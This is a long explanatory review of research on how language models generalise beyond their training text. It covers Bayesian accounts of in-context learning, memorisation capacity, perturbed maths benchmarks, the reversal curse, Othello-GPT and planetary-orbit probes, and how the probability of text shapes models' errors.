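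Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed this test in some settings. Their forecasts were steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones, and Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. The result rules out the simplest account, in which the model is identifying one fixed coin. But web text contains many sequences that drift or follow a pattern, and a Bayesian predictor that allowed for these could also fail the test. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) also points out that Xie's theorem doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

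The Bayesian account also predicts where models should fail. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on paired symbols with a fixed code, then shuffled the tokens so that the pairs no longer changed independently. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's loss was still 2.309 bits per token higher than that of a predictor that knew the new source, compared with 2.299 bits for a Bayesian predictor with the same outdated assumptions. More evidence couldn't help either predictor, because the new source wasn't among the hypotheses they were averaging.

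### From single tokens to whole passages

Good predictions of single tokens don't obviously lead to good passages. A model that looks only at the previous two words can nearly always choose a plausible next word and still produce incoherent sentences. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that minimising the next-token loss can prevent this.

Their theorem concerns tests that read the beginning of a real document and the next *k* tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. The test then flags the passage or lets it pass. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's passages and how often it flags real ones. The theorem gives a model for which no test below a chosen size has an advantage greater than a chosen number, ε. The proof works as follows:

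1. Suppose some test flags the model's passages more often than real ones, with an advantage of *a*.
2. A new model could make every flagged passage less probable and the others more probable. This would bring it closer to real text and lower its loss by at least a²/(4k) nats per token.
3. The new model has to contain the test, so it is somewhat larger than the old one.
4. If a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by at least ε²/(4k), no test of the chosen size has an advantage above ε.

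Developers don't need to know what the tests are. They only need to minimise the loss and check that a slightly larger model brings almost no improvement. The required model size grows with the cube of *k* and in proportion to the size of the tests, but doesn't depend on the length of the document.

A model can have nearly the best possible loss and still make an error that any reader would notice. Suppose a model leaves brackets unmatched in 10 percent of its 100-token passages and real text never does. Correcting this is guaranteed to lower the loss by only 0.000025 nats per token. The difference in loss between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 is 80 times as large and is still tiny on the company's chart.

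Several of the theorem's conditions are far from ordinary practice. It applies to recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time into a fixed-size memory, not to transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at a given size, which no known method guarantees. Although the model's size stays manageable, its running time can grow exponentially with *k*. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some texts. For example, a document might give a large number followed by its prime factors. A test can check the factors by multiplying them, but a model has to find the factors before it can write them.

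The theorem also leaves open how much training text is needed. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) studies the related question of how far the loss on new text can exceed the loss on training text. In its experiments on simple stories, giving the model more context lowered both losses but widened the gap between them.

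The theorem's most important limit for general ability is that it compares the model only with its training text, starting from passages of that text. It doesn't cover prompts of a kind that the text doesn't contain, and it doesn't guarantee correct answers. If 5 percent of the proofs in the training text contain a mistake, a model that makes mistakes in 5 percent of its proofs will pass every test.

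### Equal loss, different behaviour

Two models with the same loss can behave in completely different ways outside the training text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained small transformers on strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as "aaabbb". These strings follow two rules: the numbers of *a*s and *b*s are equal, and no *a* comes after a *b*. The researchers then gave the models beginnings that broke the second rule, such as "abaa", and checked whether the models still followed the first, for example by adding two *b*s.

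The loss can't favour either choice, because such a beginning never occurs in the training text. Yet the models balanced the letters 43.7 percent of the time, while untrained models never did. Two other models, trained with extra helpful or misleading examples, reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings but performed very differently on the broken ones. So something other than the loss must have led the original models to apply the first rule that often.

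Reizinger and colleagues also found a gap in Xie's argument, which assumes that a model has learned the probabilities of its training text exactly. Long few-shot prompts are extremely rare in that text, so a model could answer them wrongly with almost no increase in loss. They proved that for any margin, however small, some predictor has a loss within that margin of the ideal and still fails on sufficiently long prompts.

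A network's design can also affect how well it performs tasks, even when its loss is about the same. In Xie's experiments, a 12-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 and answered 81 percent of prompts correctly. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96 percent correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's structure may suit the process that generated the text. In Hong Liu's experiments, models with the same minimal loss also performed differently on later tasks.

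Such preferences may come from simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple function among the many that fit the data. Reizinger and colleagues review evidence for this bias from several kinds of network. Networks that take strings of bits and answer yes or no tend to compute functions with short descriptions, even when their weights are random. Networks also often learn roughly linear functions before more complicated ones. A common explanation is that many more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one.

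This bias could explain why training would prefer short rules even though the loss ignores their length, which the compression argument left unexplained. But a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a person. Feder and Urbanke treat a network's architecture as a set of starting assumptions that makes some predictors easier to learn than others. A crude shortcut can also be simpler than the right rule. In Zhao's experiments on forming questions, some models learned to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, a rule that is easy to describe but wrong.

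### What a limited learner takes from its data

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Among all programs that run within a given time, they choose the one with the smallest total of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data with it. They call the length of this program the data's epiplexity. The number of encoding bits measures how random the data look to that learner.

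The loss during training gives a rough estimate of how much structure a model has learned. Researchers add up how far the loss on each new token exceeds the model's final loss. If the excess averages 0.1 bits over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes. The estimate is low for random noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because it falls at once.

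Their experiment with chess games shows that a model with a higher loss can have learned more. They wrote out the same games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. In the first format, the model can work out the position by following the moves. In the second, it has to infer how the game could have reached that position, which is harder. The second format gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on the second format solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the first, and were considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

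Limited computing power can lead a model to learn more concepts. On rule 54, models that predicted the final row directly seemed to learn more and more about recurring patterns that move along the row and collide. Models trained to write out the intermediate rows did worse at first, but with enough computing power they suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the eight-bit rule step by step. That shortest program compressed the data better but contained no knowledge of the moving patterns.

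Finzi and colleagues also found more structure in web text than in chess games or small images. Over 99 percent of the information in the images looked random to their models. The difference between text and images fits the observation that training on text improves performance on a wider range of tasks than training on images does. But epiplexity measures how much a model has learned, not whether that knowledge is useful for a given task, as the equal scores on chess puzzles illustrate. The models trained for this comparison had at most 160 million parameters.

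### How far each argument reaches

The compression argument and Cao and Vempala's theorem directly support only the mildest form of generalisation, to new text of the same kind. The theorem extends this from single tokens to passages. This is still a substantial result because the web contains proofs, programs and translations as well as ordinary prose, and a model that could continue all of these convincingly would have many useful abilities.

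The Bayesian account applies to some tasks that nobody trained the model to do. For example, it fits GPT-2's ability to translate a little French, because GPT-2's training text included French sentences followed by translations. The model needs to recognise from the prompt that it is in a document of this kind. The account gives no reason to expect success when nothing in training had a similar hidden cause, and models did badly in such cases in Xie's experiments and in those of Feder and Urbanke.

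For cases unlike anything in training, success depends on which of the many equally good predictors training finds. Simplicity bias gives some reason for optimism, but it is only a tendency, and Reizinger's models failed to balance the letters more often than they succeeded. Branwen's pretraining thesis therefore depends on how networks learn as well as on what text contains. Even if a general rule is the best way to predict some kind of text, only tests on new cases can show whether a particular model has learned it.

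## Tests of generalisation against memorisation

A test of generalisation needs cases the model has not seen, and these are hard to find when it has trained on most public text. Researchers normally keep test questions out of the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explain why this no longer works for large models. Many common benchmarks appear in the trillions of tokens that developers train on, and filters that match strings of words miss reworded questions. Training on a reworded question can still raise a model's score on the original.

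A correct answer may come from a stored copy of that answer, a stored solution to a nearly identical problem, or a general method. To tell these apart, researchers have altered known problems, traced answers to training documents, and trained models on artificial worlds whose rules the researchers know completely. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 provide another kind of test, because there was no published proof to copy.

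### How much a model can store

A model that reproduces a training text hasn't necessarily memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a text that states the value of 2 to the power 100, which a model could calculate. They measure memorisation by compression instead. Suppose a passage takes 100 bits to encode with a reference model that knows the general patterns of such text, and 30 bits with the model under test. The model under test has memorised 70 bits about that passage.

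To find the most a model can memorise, researchers trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens, which have no patterns to learn. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each random token carries exactly 11 bits of information. The total a model memorised rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

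Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter in small transformers that had to learn random labels. In all these experiments, storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the ratio depends on the network and on what it has to store.

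At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. If each token takes 2.8 bits to encode, which is roughly Chinchilla's loss, the model could store only about 10 billion tokens, or 0.07 percent of its training text.

The model could still have stored the answers to a particular test. GSM8K is a widely used collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Even at 100 bits per problem, about 240,000 parameters, or 0.003 percent of the model, could hold the whole set.

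Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text from which they had removed all duplicates. On very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. With enough data, they completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen. A model's loss on new text rose as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model without room for individual passages has to share information between them, which leads it to learn general patterns.

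Today's models train on far more text than they can store, so on this evidence they shouldn't have memorised the average passage. But this doesn't rule out memorisation of passages that appear hundreds of times on the web. People often copy famous problems and popular benchmarks, so models may have memorised those.

### Changing the numbers in known problems

A simple way to test whether a model has memorised an answer is to change the question slightly. To build the GSM-Symbolic test, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, then filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. The variants required the same steps as the originals, but the 25 models tested were generally less accurate on them. In a harder version, a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under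 Structured Perturbations* (2026). The GSM-Symbolic results became one of the best-known arguments that language models don't reason.

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined the main version with 20 of the original models, all open-weight. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. Much of the difficulty in detecting a change comes from the small number of original questions. A model that gets 85 of them right has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and writing 50 variants of each question doesn't make the original score more precise.

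The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to the claim in the 2024 study. This difference accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four other prompts that formatted the solutions in the worked examples differently.

These results undermine the claim that all the models were reciting memorised answers. They don't show that the other 12 models did equally well on the new versions, since a test with so few original questions could easily miss a drop of two or three points. Larger numbers also can't fully explain the drops in accuracy. If arithmetic were the only problem, letting a model write a program to do the calculation should help, but *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that this was the least robust method on the new versions. A program doesn't help when the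 model misreads the problem, because it then carries out the wrong calculation.

Some newer models still do worse on altered problems. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found a drop in every model it tested on GSM-Symbolic, and *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) found one in open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. *Measuring Stability* (August 2026) altered the same 100 problems in seven ways, each to several degrees. The stronger models mostly handled new wording and formats.

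The models failed most clearly on questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to say there is no answer. A model might answer anyway because it recognises a familiar problem and solves that one instead, or because it learned in post-training to always give an answer. The score alone doesn't show whether the model failed to understand the problem or has a habit of answering.

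### Facts that models learn in only one direction

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this. To be sure the facts were new, they invented people and works, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne and the piece *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of every fact, and asked about them in both directions.

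| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the training text had put the name before the description, prompting with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. Poor elicitation is therefore an unlikely explanation, because a model that knew the name but failed to produce it should still have given it a higher probability. Models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference but had not learned its result from training on the fact.

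Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name comes first in the training data.

The training objective gives a natural explanation. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" raises the probability of the title after the name, but doesn't reward raising the probability of the name after the title. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified transformer, that training on one direction alone leaves the model with no preference for the right answer in the other direction.

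Experiments support this account. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama got none right. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) greatly improved models' answers to reversed questions by training them on text in both directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study, found that models understood inverse relations, and that training on both orders nearly removed the gap between forward and reversed questions.

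These remedies may add the missing facts without teaching the rule. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models whose training had fixed the problem and found little sign that they stored a single fact that worked in both directions. The models seemed to store a separate entry for each direction.

The gap between direct and reversed questions is much smaller in recent commercial models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first showed it the original passage up to the missing answer. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 could answer 82.9 percent of direct questions and 74 percent of reversed ones about the facts it had stored. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. For most models, reversed multiple-choice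 questions were no harder than direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models know the link in both directions and have trouble only with recall. A simpler possibility is that the models use only the forward fact. If a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and lists Tom Cruise among the options, a model can recall who Tom Cruise's mother is and match the name. A reasoning model could do the same by listing likely candidates and checking each one. Wikipedia facts also appear all over the web, often in both orders, so the better scores don't show that current models infer a reversed fact from a single direction. Fine-tuning them on invented facts, as Berglund's team did with GPT-3, would test this more directly.

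### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis and colleagues approached the problem from the other end and asked which training documents had made a model's answer more probable. The exact method would be to remove a document, train the model again and compare the results, which is far too expensive for millions of documents. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of a document *x* on an answer *y* by

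influence = ∇log p(y)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(x)

The first factor is the direction that would make the answer more probable, and the last is the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. If the two directions roughly agree, the influence is positive. H describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for some combinations of parameters moving more easily than others. As a check, the team removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

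They applied the method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and to 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required the model to do two-step arithmetic, find the slope of a line between two points, or solve a simple equation.

| Finding | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
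|---|---|---|
| Factual questions whose answer was in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Times the answer to a reasoning question was in the 500 most influential documents | 2 | 0 |
| Slope questions with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The collection contained the answers to some reasoning steps, but the documents with those answers had little influence. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found such documents outside the 500 most influential. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation, for instance in a JavaScript function that computes a slope. The same documents also tended to influence different reasoning questions of the same kind, while each factual question depended on its own set. To check whether this overlap arose only because the reasoning questions looked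 alike, Ruis and colleagues tested similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and found mostly no such overlap.

They concluded that the models had learned procedures from examples and applied them to new numbers. However, 2.5 billion tokens are a small sample of the pretraining data, and the documents that mattered most might be elsewhere. A model seems unlikely to depend on a few rare documents for problems as easy as (7 − 4) × 7, but the study can't rule this out. The method also treated attention as fixed and ignored the data used for fine-tuning.

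Even if the conclusion is right, the generalisation is fairly modest, because the models had seen the slope formula many times and didn't have to invent it. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports the same view, since pretraining on the output of simple algorithms improved particular algorithmic skills. Applying a known method to new numbers is still very useful, and it is more than looking up answers.

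### A board game and the motion of planets

Researchers can know exactly what a model has seen if they train it on an artificial world. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on the moves of Othello, a game played on an 8-by-8 board. A player may place a disc only where it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole game so far. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the board or the rules.

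After training on 20 million random games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 percent. The sequences of moves that opened with C5 were new to this copy, although some of the board positions were not, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

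They then trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe was wrong on as few as 1.7 percent of squares, while the same kind of probe on an untrained model was wrong on about 26 percent. A simpler, linear probe did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe also worked if it labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of by colour.

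A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as having the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT had formed something like an internal board and used it to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) supports the same conclusion.

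In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They argue that a model that has learned how a world works should use that knowledge when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly.

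They then trained it further to give the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The researchers used a program to search for a formula that described the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*)), where *m* is a mass, which does not depend on distance. When a simple method was given the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time from the same examples.

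The team also retested Othello with new models. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9 percent of the time, but when it learned new tasks, it tended to treat two different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Another model, fine-tuned to reproduce the board, often made errors that didn't change which moves were legal, so it had recovered enough of the board for its original task.

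The two Othello studies are compatible. Li's experiments show that the board is represented well enough to control the next move, and Vafa's show that a model doesn't necessarily rely on that representation for other purposes. Pretraining on Othello still helped with some new tasks. For example, the pretrained transformer correctly judged which colour had more discs 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights.

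The way the researchers presented the data may partly explain the model's failure on the planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Its map of space was still rough after training, and a model can't find a law about distance without measuring distance accurately.

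Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary coordinates, adding a little noise to make their predictions more stable. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they received. With only two, a linear probe recovered the force almost exactly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit). With 100, the R² for force was about 0.9, but the model represented the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, the geometry that Johannes Kepler described decades before Newton explained it.

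The model with the longer memory also predicted the orbits better, which makes Vafa's result less surprising. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so the orbits were exact ellipses and Kepler's geometry was enough to predict them. The training objective didn't require Newton's law. The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the explanation a physicist would want, but a simulation in which the orbits aren't always ellipses would be a fairer test of whether prediction can lead to that explanation.

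Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the values at the others. They did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although descriptions of Newton's law are common in the kind of text such models train on. The test was small, and newer models may do better, but knowing a law is a separate ability from recognising where it applies.

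### Whether size or variety helps

Scale has helped with some of these failures much more than others. Stronger models handle reworded school problems well, but the reversal curse persisted in GPT-3 at every size that Berglund's team tested, up to 175 billion parameters. Expanding the fine-tuning set from 3,000 to 40,000 examples made no difference.

In Calderon's results for Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had failed to store fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. The share that a model had stored but couldn't recall without reasoning grew to as much as 40 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that size improves storage more than recall. Some of the growth was unavoidable, though, because the smallest model had stored only 15 percent of the facts, so the share it had stored but couldn't recall could not exceed 15 percent.

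Larger models also seem to generalise more. Ruis and colleagues found that both of their models relied less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts, and that the difference was greater in the larger model. In Zhao's addition experiments, larger models generalised to longer sums in a greater share of runs.

Compositional generalisation, a particularly important case, means recombining known parts in new ways. A person who has seen red cubes and blue balls can recognise a red ball. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this in image models by separately varying the number of images, the number of concepts and the share of possible combinations in the training data. More data alone didn't produce the ability, but a greater variety of combinations did, because it led the models to represent an object as a sum of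 separate parts, such as one for colour and one for shape.

Such a representation greatly reduces the number of combinations a model has to see. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. If a model represents each object as a colour part plus a shape part, it has only 20 parts to learn, and 19 well-chosen combinations are enough to work out the other 81. A model that stores each combination separately has to see all 100, and more pictures of the same 19 won't help it. Uselis and colleagues proved that the additive structure allows perfect generalisation from few combinations. They found this structure only partly developed in existing image models such as CLIP, which did better than chance but far from perfectly.

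Variety seems to matter for language models too, though they may differ from image models. Training on thousands more facts in one order didn't fix the reversal curse, but training on examples in both orders largely did. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, 100 two-step programs gave a model an ability that reinforcement learning hadn't produced without them. A larger training set usually contains more kinds of example as well as more text, so a benefit that people attribute to the amount of data may come from its variety.

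### Proofs that nobody had written

Memorisation can't explain a correct solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof was also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions that month with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

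Much of the material in such a proof may be familiar, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from known lemmas and techniques, and finding a combination that works can be the hard part. The proof is therefore at least compositional generalisation, on a far larger scale than in tests with coloured shapes or two-step programs. People who know the field would have to judge whether it also contains a new idea, because the Lean check can't establish that. But it is no longer reasonable to claim that systems built on language models can only return what someone has already written.

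The proof is much weaker evidence about what predicting text contributes, because current models also depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Developers can also run many of them at once. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). That equals about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent.

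When a computer can check proofs, a system needs only one correct attempt, so a high pass@k is enough even if its pass@1 is tiny. A published proof therefore shows that a system can solve a problem, but not how reliably it does so or how many other open problems it tried and failed to solve.

To help show what pretraining contributes, researchers could give base models with different losses the same post-training and equal time to search for solutions to the same unsolved problems. Comparing these models would be more informative than testing a network with no pretraining, which would almost certainly fail because it would produce hardly any successes for reinforcement learning to reward.

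## Three levels of analysis applied to language models

A researcher could explain why a model gets a sum right by describing the text it trained on, the steps it follows or the numbers inside it. In *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at each of three levels. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and why it needs solving. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents information and the steps it carries out. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

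### From a cash register to a language model

A cash register, one of Marr's own examples, adds prices because addition fits what shoppers expect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) mentions one such expectation, that the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the items. Multiplying the prices would also satisfy this, but shoppers also expect to pay the same total if they split their shopping into two piles. With prices of 2, 3 and 4, adding gives 9 either way, while multiplying gives 24 for everything together but 6 + 4 = 10 if the last item goes in its own pile.

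We can know that a machine adds without knowing how. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, explain that Marr placed the choice of numerals for an adding machine, whether Arabic, Roman or binary, at the algorithmic level. The choice affects the steps. A machine using Arabic numerals can add column by column and carry, while one using Roman numerals can pool the symbols and simplify them, so that VII and VI become VVIII and then XIII. Either procedure could run on metal wheels or on a chip, a difference that belongs to the implementation level.

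These questions are harder to answer for a language model that completes "47 + 38 =" with "85". At the computational level, the problem could be adding numbers or predicting what comes next in web text. The two nearly always give the same answer, but a perfect predictor of web text would give "5" some probability after "2 + 2 =", because people quote George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

At the algorithmic level, several procedures would give 85, and each would tend to produce different mistakes:

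| Procedure | How it reaches 85 | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Column by column | 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 | Ten too small, and only in sums with a carry |
| Rough size and last digit | The total is in the eighties and ends in 5 | Ten too large or too small, with or without a carry |
| Stored answers | The model recalls 85 | Most common on sums that are rare in the training text |

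GPT-3's failures to carry a 1 fit the first procedure best, but other models may add differently. The order in which models write digits also limits which procedures they can use. If each digit is a separate token, the model must write the 8 before the 5, although the 8 depends on the carry from 7 + 8. A model that answers directly must therefore work out the carry internally before it writes the 8. A reasoning model can first write out the columns from right to left.

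At the implementation level, an explanation would identify the weights and attention heads that carry out the steps.

### Predicting mistakes from the training problem

For most language models, the training objective is what researchers understand best, because people chose it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues used it to predict which tasks would be hard for models. The first version of their study, *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), compares this to explaining an animal's abilities by the problems its ancestors faced. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds a year and have to find them again. They do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on stored seeds.

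The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), derives its main prediction from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

A model that selects the most probable output doesn't need P(input), which is the same for every candidate. It needs only the likelihood, P(input | output), and the prior, P(output), which is how probable the output is as a piece of text. If several outputs could go with the input, the more probable text has an advantage.

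The prior shouldn't matter when only one output is right. The rot-13 cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one solution. The likelihood is 1 for that solution and 0 for everything else, and multiplying 0 by any prior still gives 0. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a wrong answer with a small likelihood can still come out more probable than the right one if its prior is large enough.

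One of the test messages was "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons." GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed", which differs by one letter and makes a far more ordinary sentence. Suppose that "changed" is 1,000 times as probable in this sentence, and that the model's estimates of the likelihood are slightly off:

| Word | True likelihood | Model's estimate | Relative prior | Estimate × prior |
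|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| changed | 0 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 |

The model would favour the wrong word by 11 to 1, even though its estimates from the cipher alone favour the right one by 90 to 1. If its estimate for "changed" fell to 0.0001, it would favour the right word by 9 to 1. The bias should therefore be strongest where a model has learned the task poorly. From this, McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones. They expected the probability of the input to matter less, because networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble familiar ones.

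### The results for GPT-4

GPT-4, released in 2023, behaved much as predicted. The table combines figures from the 2023 version with the counting results that Ku and colleagues report.

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 97% when the answer was 30 | 17% when the answer was 29 |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% for probable sentences | 13% for improbable word sequences |
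| Reversing a list of words | 97% for probable sentences | 53% for improbable word sequences |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |

In one example, GPT-4 was given 29 letters to count and answered 30, a number that appears in text much more often than 29. When McCoy's team had models count words, GPT-4's accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the number was (0.84) than with how large it was (0.70).

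The type of cipher mattered even more than the message. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts online, but under 3 percent with any other shift. A person who can shift letters back by 13 places can also shift them back by 12. When GPT-4 failed, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as Hamlet's "To be or not to be", for an unrelated message. The Bayesian argument predicts such errors when a model can extract almost nothing from the input and relies almost entirely on its prior.

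Claude 3, another model in the study, did well on some rare shifts, so it probably had a more general way of decoding. Both models had learned to predict text, so the training objective alone can't explain the difference. The objective explains why a certain kind of mistake is likely, and the algorithm a model has learned determines whether it makes that mistake.

McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do them. They also point out that any system trained to model the statistics of text would probably show the same bias. Their results are good evidence that the probability of text matters, but they can't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause.

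### What has changed with reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of the reasoning model o1. o1 decoded 92 percent of the most probable messages and 47 percent of the least probable. Both figures are far higher than GPT-4's. The gap between them was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4, but the ratio between them fell from about four to about two.

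o1 had much less trouble with rare tasks. It made acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 percent accuracy, compared with 100 percent for first letters. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the message was improbable. Even where accuracy was the same, o1 sometimes wrote far more reasoning tokens for the rare version of a task. Counting these tokens would be a sensible way to test current models, which may get every answer right.

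Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model but often wrote out the letter mappings when it decoded a message. They used 25 texts made of English words and 25 made of nonsense words:

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

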